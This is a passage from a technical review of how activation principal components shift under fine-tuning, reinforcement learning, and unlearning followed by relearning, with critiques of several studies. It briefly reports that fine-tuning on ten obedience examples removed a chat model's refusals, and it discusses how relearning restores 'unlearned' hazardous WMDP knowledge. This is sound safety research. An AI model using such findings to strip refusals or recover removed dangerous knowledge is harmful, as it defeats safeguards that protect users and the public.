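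"Nearly identical" is a little strong. The cosines correspond to angles of 22, 30 and 34 degrees. Lu and colleagues also list the five roles at each end of every component, and on each of the three components only three of the ten roles appear in both models' lists. Still, two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine very close to zero, so the components clearly persisted to a large extent. Measuring the overlap between the two models' top-three subspaces would show whether some of the remaining difference is just mixing among the three components.

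The role vectors had cosines above 0.99 between the two versions of Gemma. Despite the high cosines, this may be weaker evidence than the result for the components. If Lu and colleagues computed the cosines before subtracting the overall average, the large part that all activations share could account for most of the similarity. Comparing them with the cosine between two different roles would help test this.

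Averaging limits what the result implies for ordinary activations. Each role vector averages over many responses and tokens, which removes most of the variation due to particular words, positions and questions, so the PCA mainly describes differences between roles. On ordinary assistant responses from a chat dataset, these components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the activation variance. The leading components of the raw token activations could therefore change considerably during instruction tuning while the role components stayed the same, or the reverse.

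Giving both models the same responses is the right choice for isolating the effect of the weights, because differences in what the models write cannot affect the comparison. But a bard's answers contain different words from a consultant's, and any competent model will represent that difference. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can represent these characters along similar directions when it reads about them, but not that it would vary as much along those directions when writing its own text.

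Some evidence suggests that the direction also has a similar function in base and instruction-tuned models. Lu and colleagues defined an Assistant Axis as the average assistant activation minus the average over the fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Steering an instruction-tuned model away from the assistant end made it more willing to claim another identity. Steering base models towards the assistant end mainly promoted helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, and made spiritual characters less likely. This suggests that instruction tuning reused an existing direction and attached the assistant character to one end of it.

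### Lost performance without a lasting shift

A component can also survive training that makes the model much worse at a task. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0), and after that on questions about 20,000 new people (Task 1), which required it to learn new facts.

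Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1. To check whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on half of the Task 0 questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the held-out half returned to nearly 100% for models taken from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of Task 1. Since the retraining data did not contain the tested facts, the model must have retained most of them. They conclude that it had lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

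They then compared the residual stream at different points in training. In their plots, the horizontal axis is the difference between the average activations at the two points, and the vertical axis is the main principal component at the earlier point, so these plots have a different meaning from the PCA shifts described above.

| Training period | Shift along the main component |
|---|---|
| All of Task 0 | Clear |
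| Task 1, steps 100 to 150 | Clear |
| Task 1, step 200 to the end | Clear |
| Task 1, start to end | Almost none |

The early and later changes in Task 1 therefore seem to cancel out along this component. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the question-answering pattern that both tasks share. Yet accuracy on Task 0 was about 20% at the end of Task 1, a loss of about 80 percentage points. Comparing the model's main component before and after Task 1 would show almost no shift and miss this loss. Comparing only the endpoints can also hide large movements between them.

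Zheng and colleagues support their account with a theorem about a simplified network of linear layers. The theorem assumes that each weight update ΔW is orthogonal to the existing weights W (WᵀΔW = 0) and concludes that the activations change in a direction nearly orthogonal to their main component. The bound they prove limits movement along the main component to the order of δ + ε, where δ bounds the size of the weights (not the shift in the mean, as above) and ε bounds the size of the update. But an update of size ε can move the activations by only about ε in any direction, so the bound does not show that the change is nearly orthogonal. Their experiments give a better reason to take the idea seriously.

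Zheng and colleagues included the down-projection of the feed-forward layers, W_down, in their analysis of the weights. A change in W_down can alter the MLP output only within the space spanned by the columns of that change. They used an SVD to find this space for different training periods and measured the average angle between the spaces. The first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same space as Task 0 had, which fits the idea that these steps undid what Task 0 had taught. Later steps changed the weights of the bottom layers in clearly different directions.

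These angles also need a baseline, because they depend on the dimension of each space. If a space spans 700 of the 768 dimensions, even a random vector will lie only about 17 degrees from it. A small angle could therefore reflect a high-dimensional update instead of a shared one. The large angles in the bottom layers are less likely to be an effect of dimension.

A similar reversal occurred in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten examples that told the model to be absolutely obedient raised the share of harmful requests it did not refuse from 0% to 99.8%. Fine-tuning on ten refusals then reduced that share to 0.8%. The test did not include the requests refused in those ten examples, so the model probably still had most of what it needed to recognize a harmful request after the first fine-tuning.

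### Supervised and reinforcement training

Different training methods can move the activations by different amounts. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Huan and colleagues compared the two by training Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same maths problems. The supervised versions imitated correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, with or without its long "thinking" text. The reinforcement learning version received a reward for reaching the right answer.

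The PCA shift values come from the hidden states of each layer, a term that usually means the residual stream. The last column gives average accuracy on four tests of skills such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. The base model scored 45.7%.

| Training | Shift, maths | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Non-reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |
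| Supervised, with thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| Supervised, without thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0% |

Reinforcement learning produced the smallest shift in every category. Huan and colleagues conclude that it preserves the model's general representations, while supervised training disrupts them and so damages unrelated skills.

The non-reasoning results do not support that explanation very well. Reinforcement learning and supervised training with thinking produced nearly equal shifts, but their accuracies differed by 32 percentage points. Supervised training without thinking produced three times the shift of supervised training with thinking, but scored higher. Averaging over layers could hide larger differences, or the changes that matter could lie outside PC1 and PC2. Either way, this PCA shift is a poor guide to how much ability a model has lost.

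Some of the loss may come from a habit of reasoning at length about everything. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, a supervised model wrote at length about how to interpret the request, including 3,120 repetitive tokens, while the reinforcement-trained model wrote the email. A model with this habit may fail short-answer tests even if its representations of the relevant content are intact, much like the model in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

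Huan and colleagues' analysis of the outputs better supports the claim that reinforcement learning changes the model less. They measured the KL divergence from the base model, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token. On an instruction-following test, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after supervised training without thinking. On maths problems, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372.

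Huan and colleagues also measured PCA shift in a range of released models. Most models trained with reinforcement learning had non-reasoning shifts below 3, while most supervised models had far higher shifts. But General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B, trained with reinforcement learning, had a shift of 64.8, and two supervised 32-billion-parameter models had shifts of only 7.5. When Huan and colleagues trained a supervised counterpart to General-Reasoner from the same base model and dataset, its shift was 118.2. This controlled pair is more convincing than the wider survey, because the surveyed models also differ in starting model and training data.

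The largest shifts are hard to interpret as changes in ordinary content. OpenThinker2 and OpenThinker3, two supervised models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had non-reasoning shifts of 5,486 and 5,228, while a third, S1.1-7B, had a shift of 206. As described earlier, PC1 held 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream at the middle block of Qwen-2.5-7B, so shifts in the thousands probably reflect a change in the number or size of massive activations. Refitting the PCA without tokens that have extreme activations would test this. It would also help check Huan and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more stable, since the raw distances depend on the size of each model's activations.

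**Why reinforcement learning might change less.** Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, propose that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often leaves a model in a "lazy" regime. The weights stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves like its linear approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original weights and θ the new weights. Under this approximation, training changes how the model uses its existing features but adds no substantially new ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that the approximation often fitted reasoning models well and that their features differed very little from those of the base model.

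They do not think this holds for all reinforcement learning. Training on hard problems changed the representations most but produced only modest overall gains, and long training on them made the models forget easier problems. In a small image-classification experiment, networks whose earlier training had been more unbalanced took longer to learn the rare classes. The small shifts in Huan and colleagues' models could therefore depend partly on the training problems not being too hard for the base model.

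*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one fixed sparse autoencoder to 13 checkpoints from reinforcement learning. Most features' average activity barely changed, with substantial changes concentrated in about ten features. The largest change in a feature's average was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The features that became more active mostly concerned formatting and the structure of reasoning, while those that became less active related more to the content of the problems.

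This looks like a shift in the means along existing directions. However, a fixed autoencoder uses the same directions for every checkpoint, so it could not have found a new one. Its reconstruction error would provide a partial check, since a steady rise during training might mean that the activations were moving into directions the autoencoder did not cover.

### Applying the measures to a feed-forward layer

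The principal components of the residual stream can match before and after fine-tuning even when those of a particular MLP do not. If an MLP contributes 2% of the residual stream's variance, fine-tuning could replace its output completely and leave the stream's leading components almost unchanged.

A feed-forward layer whose weights have not changed will produce different activations if fine-tuning has altered an earlier layer. To separate this effect from changes in the layer's own weights, a researcher can record the original model's inputs to the layer and feed them to both versions of the layer. Any difference in the results must come from the layer's own weights. Running the original layer on inputs recorded from each model isolates the effect of the earlier layers.

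Components of the hidden activations can be compared directly between a model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts with the same neurons in the same order. Two models trained separately from scratch can't be compared this way, because the 50th neuron in one has no particular relation to the 50th in the other. Comparing components of both the hidden activations and the MLP output would be more informative than comparing either alone. If the hidden components stay the same while the output components change, the change probably comes from W_down. If the hidden components change but the output components do not, the new variation may lie mostly in directions that W_down maps to zero.

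## How components change during unlearning and relearning

Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so the measures from the previous section also apply to it, but there are now three models to compare: the original, the unlearned one and the relearned one. If unlearning moves the activations and a brief relearning test moves them back, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. If they don't move back, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may be broken.

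### Four outcomes

Xu and colleagues classify unlearning by whether it is reversible, meaning that relearning restores the original performance, and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that performance collapses on the retain set and unrelated tasks as well as the forget set.

| | Relearning restores performance | Relearning does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage mostly limited to the forget set | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic |
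| General collapse | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

Someone who asks for data to be deleted wants irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. Catastrophic forgetting makes the model useless until someone repairs it, and after reversible forgetting the model still holds the data in some form.

The main tests applied unlearning to Yi-6B on arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, and to Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems. Some runs used a single unlearning request, while others used up to 100 in sequence, each starting from the model the previous request had produced.

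The six main methods belong to three families. Gradient ascent trains on the forget set with the sign reversed, so that the text becomes less probable. Two variants add a second objective on the retain set: either ordinary training, or a penalty for changing the model's predictions there. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the forget set less probable, but multiplies the gradient-ascent update by

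2 / (1 + exp(−β(log p − log p₀)))

where p is the text's current probability, p₀ its original one and β a constant. The weight starts at 1. If β is 0.1, it falls to about 0.013 once log p has dropped by 50, so NPO largely stops pushing on text that is already improbable, whereas gradient ascent keeps going. NPO also has a variant with the prediction penalty. The sixth method trains on random labels in place of the correct ones.

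The table shows results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Relearning used the forget set.

| Requests | Learning rate | Forget accuracy: unlearned, relearned | Retain accuracy: unlearned, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.4%, 76.6% | 54.0%, 65.2% |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1%, 80.0% | 6.2%, 64.9% |
| 6 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 36.3%, 70.5% | 36.1%, 58.7% |
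| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0%, 2.1% | 0.0%, 1.8% |

In the second and fourth rows, both models have lost nearly all their accuracy after unlearning. Relearning restores one but not the other, so accuracy after unlearning is a poor indicator of whether the forgetting will last. The run whose forgetting lasted was still unsuccessful, because it also destroyed performance on the retain set.

The same hyperparameters can lead to different outcomes in different models. Yi-6B recovered after unlearning with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 100 requests, but Qwen-2.5-7B did not. With the same settings, gradient ascent reduced Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 80.1% to zero, and relearning left it at zero. Xu and colleagues also ran a membership test, which uses a model's token probabilities to predict whether it was trained on a given text, and on which guessing scores 50%. Qwen's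 score fell from 99.3% to 5.5% after unlearning and returned to 99.2% after relearning, so relearning restored the trace of the texts in the model's probabilities but not its ability to solve the maths problems.

The 5.5% means that the forget set now looked so improbable that anyone could pick it out by reversing the test. The figure is therefore not a sign of privacy either. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a model's behaviour and internal representations.

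### The first two components

Xu and colleagues ran PCA on the "hidden activations" of each transformer layer but do not say where in the layer they measured them. The phrase usually means the residual stream after each block, and nothing in their description suggests they used the wide vector inside the MLP, so these results should not count as MLP results.

In the reversible gradient ascent runs on Yi-6B, the cosine similarity between the original and updated PC1 stayed high across layers. The mean activation moved only a limited distance along the original PC1, and relearning brought both measures close to their starting values. In the irreversible runs, the cosine similarity fell sharply, the mean activation moved a long way, and relearning reversed neither change. The mean PCA distance, which combines movement along the first two components and averages it over layers, was about 133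 on the forget set after unlearning at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and still about 105 after relearning. In a reversible run at 6 × 10⁻⁶, relearning lowered it from 31.7 to about 2.

Two other measures followed the same pattern. Centred kernel alignment stayed near 1 in the gentle runs and dropped sharply in the deep layers in the harsh runs. Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to each weight, measures how sensitive the predictions are to that weight. Harsh unlearning lowered it by several orders of magnitude in the middle and deep layers, and relearning did not raise it again.

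On Qwen-2.5-7B, gradient ascent moved the mean by thousands of units along PC1. In some of the other runs, the mean also moved far along PC1, while PC1's direction changed only moderately. A change in the number or size of massive activations could explain this, as with the OpenThinker models in the previous section, because it would move the mean along PC1 without turning PC1 much.

The experiments on further models make it possible to check how well the mean PCA distance tracks the outcome.

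| Model and method | Learning rate | Forget accuracy: unlearned, relearned | Mean PCA distance: unlearned, relearned | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 75.2%, 77.2% | 25.9, 1.8 | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 48.4%, 77.0% | 40.4, 10.6 | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3%, 4.5% | 77.5, 65.2 | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0%, 77.2% | 2.6, 0.5 | 20% |
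| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0%, 0.2% | 33.9, 32.2 | 95% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 20.6%, 43.6% | 1.3, 1.0 | 82% |

The distance a model moves during unlearning is a poor predictor of how much it forgets or later recovers. Qwen3-14B moved by 25.9 and was still at 75.2% on the forget set, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct moved by 2.6 and lost everything. Even within the Llama model, the NPO run moved half as far as the gradient-ascent run at 5 × 10⁻⁶ (1.3 against 2.6) and recovered much less. The share of the distance left after relearning separates the runs far better, but computing it requires relearning the model first, and an accuracy test at that point already shows how much the model has recovered.

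The pattern also appears with the four additional methods, so it is not specific to gradient ascent. RMU pushes activations towards a random target. UnDIAL trains the model on its own predictions with the targeted tokens made less likely, AltPO trains it to prefer alternative answers, and PDU flattens its predictions on the forget set under a constraint that protects the retain set. At the two lower learning rates, relearning returned forget accuracy on the arXiv and GitHub data to between 72% and 80% with all four methods. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it reached only 41% to 61%. UnDIAL recovered the most accuracy and had the smallest remaining distance (8.8, down from 24.7).

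### What counts as recovery

Fine-tuning a model on the forget set and then testing it on the same set cannot separate old knowledge from new learning. Several relearned models scored higher than the original, with the prediction-penalty variant of NPO reaching 83.8% against the original's 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may act as a kind of data augmentation. A simpler explanation is that the models had just trained on the test text. Fine-tuning the original model on the forget set for equally long would show how much of the gain requires unlearning.

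Relearning on other text is a fairer test. Xu and colleagues tried this with a Yi-6B model whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen to zero, and varied the amount of text relative to the size of that set.

| Relearning text | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 67.3% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Retain set | 0.1% | 11.2% | 45.2% | 75.9% |
| Unrelated text | 0.0% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 65.7% |

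The retain-set row is good evidence that the model had kept most of what it needed, since the training text included none of the forget set. The unrelated-text row is weaker evidence. The original model scored 65.5% on the retain set, which is text of the same general kind, so a recovery to 65.7% could be largely regained skill at predicting papers and code. In the same setting, methods that left the weights unchanged or only rounded them, such as rephrasing the prompt or storing the weights at lower precision, recovered essentially nothing, so probing an unlearned model with prompts would have missed most of what was still there.

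The run that came closest to the desired outcome used gradient ascent with ordinary retain-set training, restricted to the most influential weights. In Llama-3-8B, unlearning lowered forget accuracy from 76.4% to 42.6%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 49.8%. Retain accuracy fell from 63.5% to 53.5% after unlearning, then rose to 56.2% after relearning. Judging by the table above, unrelated text is the mildest of the three relearning tests, so relearning on the retain set might have undone much more of the unlearning.

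Xu and colleagues explain the two regimes by where the weights change. If unlearning adds E₁ and E₂ to the weights of two linear layers, the output changes by

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) − W₂W₁ = E₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂E₁

The last term disappears when only one layer changes, but such products accumulate when many do, and Xu and colleagues identify that accumulation with irreversible damage. They add that small changes near the output can severely reduce accuracy while the deeper representations stay intact. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Hidden features remained highly discriminative after many unlearning methods, and the apparent forgetting came mainly from a mismatch between the last-layer features and the classifier applied to them.

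The expansion bounds how far the output moves but doesn't show whether fine-tuning can restore it. The main experiments varied the learning rate and the number of requests but not which layers were trained, so they test the size of the changes more than their location. Unlearning the same model with different layers frozen, while keeping the total weight change the same, would test the effect of location.

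### Following every component of the MLP output

The mean PCA distance covers two directions per layer, while Xiao and colleagues followed the whole range of components at the MLP output of Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted the components on the original model's forget-set activations and kept them as fixed axes.

Let h_o, h_u and h_r be a token's MLP output in the original, unlearned and relearned models. The change ratio of component k is its share of the total shift:

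change ratio = |(h_u − h_o)·v_k| / (sum over j of |(h_u − h_o)·v_j|)

The recovery ratio is the fraction of that shift which relearning undoes:

recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r)·v_k / (h_u − h_o)·v_k

Suppose a token's scores on two components are 10 and 1 in the original model, 4 and 0.8 after unlearning, and 9.5 and 0.84 after relearning. The shifts are 6 and 0.2, so the change ratios are 97% and 3%. Relearning undoes 5.5 of the 6 and 0.04 of the 0.2, giving recovery ratios of 92% and 20%.

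With these two measures, Xiao and colleagues make three observations.

1. A few leading components hold most of the variance in the MLP outputs, followed by a long tail.
2. Unlearning moves the activations mostly along the leading components.
3. Relearning reverses the shifts along the leading components most, often by more than 90%.

The first observation seems to conflict with the near-full effective ranks that Wang and colleagues measured for MLP outputs. Much of the difference probably comes from the data and the formula. Wang and colleagues used 10 million varied vectors, excluded the extremely long ones and worked from singular values, whereas Xiao and colleagues used every token of a small forget set about one subject. That set consists of short sentences, so perhaps one token in twenty is a first token. In a block that writes massive activations, first tokens alone could produce a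 huge PC1.

To avoid testing relearning on the training text, Xiao and colleagues unlearned the full forget set, fine-tuned on four fifths of it and tested on the remaining fifth, which they chose to share as little information as possible with the rest. On WMDP-Cyber, gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 25.1%, about chance for four answer choices, and relearning returned it to 57.0%. After unlearning with NPO, relearning brought accuracy to 57.1%. Relearning some facts restored others, which is much better evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning than recovery on the relearned text would be.

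Even this test can include some new learning. On WMDP-Bio, the gradient-ascent model reached 69.0% accuracy after relearning, five points above the original model, so the fine-tuning must have taught it something that helps with such questions in general. The reported figure is also the peak of a smoothed accuracy curve, which biases it slightly upwards, but using the peak is reasonable for a safety evaluation, where the worst case matters.

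### How far the checks reach

The main plots come from gradient ascent with full fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues made the same plots for NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, a method that pushes MLP outputs towards being orthogonal to their original values. They also combined each of RMU and MLP Breaking with Sondej and Yang's filter, which removes leading components from each weight update. In every case, the shifts were still concentrated in the output's leading components, and recovery was still highest there. The same was true at other sites inside the MLP and with smaller forget sets.

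Another check used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that limits the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions, called the rank. The patterns held at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64 for four of the losses, so the concentration does not depend on updates being able to spread over thousands of directions, as they can in full fine-tuning.

All of these variations used Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP-Cyber. Xiao and colleagues also tested their own unlearning method on two other model families, but they do not report change or recovery ratios for them. The observations therefore hold across the training methods tested, but are much less well tested across models and subjects.

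The second observation also follows almost directly from the definition of some of the losses. MLP Breaking aims to make the new output perpendicular to the old one, and the shortest way to do that is to subtract the old output entirely. The shift along each component then equals the token's original score on it, and by definition those scores typically deviate most from the mean on the leading components. Gradient ascent and NPO are the informative cases because their losses depend only on the model's predictions, not directly on its activations.

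### Why the shift might follow the variance

Xiao and colleagues support the second observation with a theorem. The squared shift along a component, averaged over the forget set, should be proportional to the component's variance:

average of ((h_u − h_o)·v_k)² ∝ σ_k², plus a small noise term

Their derivation treats the network as linear in its weights for small changes. If training changes the weights by Δθ, the activation of token x changes by about J(x)Δθ, where J(x) contains the rate at which each entry of the activation changes with each weight. One unlearning step on token y changes the weights by −ηJ(y)ᵀg(y), where η is the learning rate and g(y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to y's activation. Substituting the second expression into the first gives

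Δh(x) ≈ −η K(x, y) g(y), with K(x, y) = J(x)J(y)ᵀ

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one token affects another. Xiao and colleagues assume that K is roughly κ times the identity matrix, with the same constant κ for every pair of tokens. The shift is then −ηκg(y), and its average square along v_k depends only on how much the gradients vary in that direction. Finally, they argue in a lemma that gradients vary most in the directions where activations do.

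The near-identity assumption is very strong. It implies that every training step moves the activations of all tokens by the same vector, whether the tokens come from a forget-set sentence about malware or from a cookery book. Unlearning could then only shift all activations together, so it could not treat the forget set differently from the retain set, which is its purpose. Xiao and colleagues say their conclusions hold under moderate departures from the assumption, but selective unlearning needs a large departure.

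A second difficulty is that the theorem treats the steps as independent and random, so their squared sum grows in proportion to their number, n. The contribution from a consistent gradient grows faster, in proportion to n². If the average gradient along a component is a fifth of its standard deviation, then after 100 steps the consistent part contributes four times as much to the squared shift as the random part. Unlearning aims to produce the consistent part, which need not follow the activations' variance. Xiao and colleagues treat the average gradient as a small correction.

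Xiao and colleagues defend the linear approximation by arguing that larger changes would ruin the model's general abilities. But the gradient-ascent run on WMDP-Cyber raised the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text by about 50%, which is not a small change. The proofs are also about the input to an MLP module, while the experiments measured its output. The theorem is best read as a sketch of why such a pattern is plausible.

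### Does the second observation restate the first?

If the theorem holds exactly, a component's squared shift is proportional to its variance, so its absolute shift divided by its standard deviation, σ_k, is the same for every component. For example, PC1 shifts ten times as far as a component with 1% of its variance, but its standard deviation is also ten times as large. Unlearning would then shift leading components no more than others relative to their usual spread, and the change ratio would mostly reproduce the spectrum.

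Shrinking every centred activation by 10% would have the same effect, even though it targets no particular knowledge. Each token's score would shift by a tenth of its value, so the change ratios would follow the spectrum exactly.

The measured concentration could still be stronger than the theorem predicts. The change ratio uses absolute shifts, which fall off more slowly than variance. In the earlier example of 4,096 components with variances proportional to 1/k^1.2, the top 32 hold about two thirds of the variance, but they would account for only about 12% of the total absolute shift if shifts were proportional to σ_k. If the first few components account for most of the total shift, either the spectrum is much steeper than this or unlearning shifts them more than in proportion to σ_k. Plotting each shift divided by σ_k would distinguish these explanations without a new experiment.

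(The proof describes the change ratio as an average of squared shifts, while the definition uses absolute values. In the two-component example, squaring would raise the first share from 97% to 99.9%, so it matters which one the plots show.)

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) fitted components to the MLP inputs at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP-Bio forget set and measured where different kinds of training changed the weights. Within the leading components analysed, the top 50 accounted for 33% to 41% of the size of the weight updates from four unlearning methods, compared with 34% for fifty steps of ordinary fine-tuning on the forget data.

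Unlearning and fine-tuning push the model in opposite directions but work in much the same subspace, which helps to explain why one undoes the other so easily. It also suggests that the concentration is a general property of gradient training. A weight matrix's update is a sum over tokens of g_t a_tᵀ, where a_t is the input activation and g_t the gradient at the output. Its effect along an input component v_k is therefore

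ΔW v_k = sum over t of g_t (a_t·v_k)

Components on which the inputs have large scores get large updates, whatever the loss. This holds without any assumption about the neural tangent kernel, but the argument applies directly only to components of the MLP input, not the output.

Sondej and colleagues also describe the top components as shared with harmless text and not specific to the forget set. The top 50 accounted for 36.4% of the variance in the retain set, so they are important there. But the forget set's variance was 3.6 to 4.3 times the retain set's along the highest components and only 1.3 to 1.4 times along the lowest ones. Taken at face value, those ratios make the top components more characteristic of the forget set. Part of the difference arises because PCA chose the directions to capture as much forget-set variance as possible.

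### Why leading components might recover first

The second theorem by Xiao and colleagues gives a formula for the recovery ratio after T relearning steps:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

Here c is a positive constant that depends on the training setup. If each step removes a fraction cσ_k² of the remaining shift, the fraction left after T steps is (1 − cσ_k²)^T, which is close to exp(−cσ_k²T) when cσ_k² is small. The shift therefore shrinks faster in components with more variance.

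If cσ_k² is 0.5 for PC1, the numbers are as follows.

| Variance relative to PC1 | Recovery after 5 steps | Steps needed for 90% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | About 5 |
| 10% | 22% | About 46 |
| 1% | 2.5% | About 460 |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | About 4,600 |

A test stopped after a few dozen steps would show PC1 fully restored and the tail almost untouched. The formula also implies that every component eventually recovers. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that minor components might never recover because they encode details of individual texts. As discussed in the section on minor components, this argument rests on an unmeasured assumption.

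The rate cσ_k² does not follow from the first theorem's assumptions alone. If the kernel is near the identity and the loss penalizes the squared distance from the original activations, the gap closes at the same rate in every direction, regardless of variance. The rate depends on variance only if the relearning loss curves more steeply along the leading components. That can happen with the usual loss for next-token prediction, because near a good fit its curvature roughly matches the variance of its gradients, and the lemma relates those gradients to the variance of the activations. The published proof does not state this step explicitly. It also assumes that relearning moves the activations back toward their original values, although many other sets of activations might produce the same correct answers.

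Xiao and colleagues do not estimate c, so the observed decline in recovery from leading to minor components supports only the direction of the prediction, not the formula. A stricter test would check whether −ln(1 − recovery) is proportional to variance, as the formula predicts. If a component with a tenth of PC1's variance recovers by 90%, one with a hundredth should recover by 21%, or by 37% with twice as many relearning steps. Measuring recovery at several points during one relearning run would show whether the curves have this shape.

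### Measuring recovery along the tail

The recovery ratio is unreliable along minor components, where the third observation depends on it most, because its denominator, the original shift, is often close to zero there. Suppose unlearning moves a score by 0.01 and relearning then moves it by 0.03 for unrelated reasons. The ratio is 3 if the second movement opposes the first and −3 if it continues in the same direction. Neither value measures recovery, and one such value can dominate an average. For example, ratios of 0.9 in three layers and −3 in a fourth average to about −0.08.

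A more stable version adds up the evidence before dividing:

recovery = average of [(h_u − h_r)·v_k × (h_u − h_o)·v_k] / average of [((h_u − h_o)·v_k)²]

The fraction of the shift that is undone is the slope of a line fitted through zero, with each token's original shift on the horizontal axis and the part undone on the vertical axis. Tokens that hardly moved have little effect on the slope. Neighbouring minor components are poorly determined in a sample this small, so it would also make sense to calculate one value for a whole block of them.

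Instability alone would make the tail noisy but would not necessarily lower its average. The same pattern appears across several losses and LoRA ranks, so the decline is unlikely to be entirely due to chance. Its steepness is less certain.

### Shifts that do not come back

The third observation fits the reversible runs of Xu and colleagues quite well, but not their irreversible runs. In one reversible run on Yi-6B, relearning removed about 93% of the distance along the first two components, although at a different site. In the irreversible runs at the highest learning rates, relearning gradient-ascent models removed only about 21% of the distance along these components in Yi-6B, 16% in Qwen3-14B and 5% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even though these two components should be the easiest to restore.

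The size of the original shift cancels out in the formula for recovery, so large and small shifts should recover by the same fraction. They did not in these runs, presumably because such heavy training takes the model far outside the range where a linear approximation holds. Easy recovery along the leading components therefore depends on the unlearning being moderate as well as on the components themselves.

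It is also unclear how closely the shifts correspond to the knowledge. The gradient-ascent model on WMDP-Cyber recovered to within 0.6 points of its original accuracy while the shifts along its minor components largely remained, so those shifts evidently did not block the answers. They may have been too small to matter, or the answers may depend mainly on the leading components.

To separate these possibilities, a researcher could run the unlearned model on held-out questions, replace its MLP outputs' scores on the leading components with the original model's scores, and see how much accuracy returns. Repeating this with the minor components, and with random sets of directions matched for the size of the shift, would show which part of the change had suppressed the answers. Xiao and colleagues report where the activations moved and how far they moved back, but neither ratio measures how those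 movements affect what the model can answer.

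## Unlearning methods that remove the leading components

If unlearning is easy to undo because it mainly moves activations along the leading components, unlearning that avoids those directions should last longer. Researchers have tested this by removing the leading components from the training signal. This affects only how each unlearning step changes the weights, so the model's activations still vary along PC1 when it runs.

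### Updates that spill over onto other facts

Sondej and Yang first asked what else changes when a model unlearns a simple fact. In Llama-3.2-1B, they computed the weight update that makes "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", and the equivalent update for "Madrid" after "The capital of Spain is". The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.84. Sondej and Yang describe this as the first update unlearning the Spanish fact 84% as strongly as the French one.

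They did not measure any loss of recall. When Sondej and colleagues reused the figure in 2026, they stated that it compares gradients and was made without running any unlearning. For a very small step, the drop in Madrid's log-probability relative to the drop in Paris's is the cosine times the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. So 84% is a fair estimate of the damage if the step is small and the gradients are about equally long.

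The overlap depended more on wording than on the fact itself. The same fact about Paris had an overlap of 54% in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. "Salt contains sodium" had an overlap of 10%. An update against the English sentence overlapped far more with a different fact in the same template than with the same fact in Portuguese.

This is because each token's update is g aᵀ, the product of the output gradient g and the input activation a, so the cosine between two updates is the cosine between their activations times the cosine between their gradients. If most of a is the same for every sentence of the form "The capital of X is", the updates will be similar too.

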